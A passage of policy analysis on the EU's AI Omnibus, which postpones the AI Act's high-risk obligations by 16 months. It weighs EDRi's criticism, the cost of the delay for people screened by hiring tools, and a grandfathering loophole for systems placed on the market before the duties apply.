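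*The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, calls the law a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". EDRi argues that the Omnibus should never have been proposed, and that it weakens the Act, emboldens industry lobbyists and damages the EU's credibility. It is hard to dispute that protection is weaker during the delay. A hiring tool that screens 50,000 applicants a month will screen 800,000 during the 16-month delay, before its provider has to meet the Act's requirements on bias, accuracy and human oversight. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but they mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong.

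The absence of standards also justifies only part of the delay. Standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied without them, at a higher cost. Legislators also postponed all the duties together, including some that hardly need a technical standard, such as employers' duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. They could have applied those duties on time and postponed only the ones that depend on detailed tests.

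Companies also have less reason now to hurry the next set of standards. They have a strong presence in the committees that write them, and they have seen that late standards can postpone the law. This does not mean that anyone delayed the earlier work on purpose.

For some systems the effect will last much longer than 16 months. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the duties apply, it can continue selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years, and would have a reason not to improve it.
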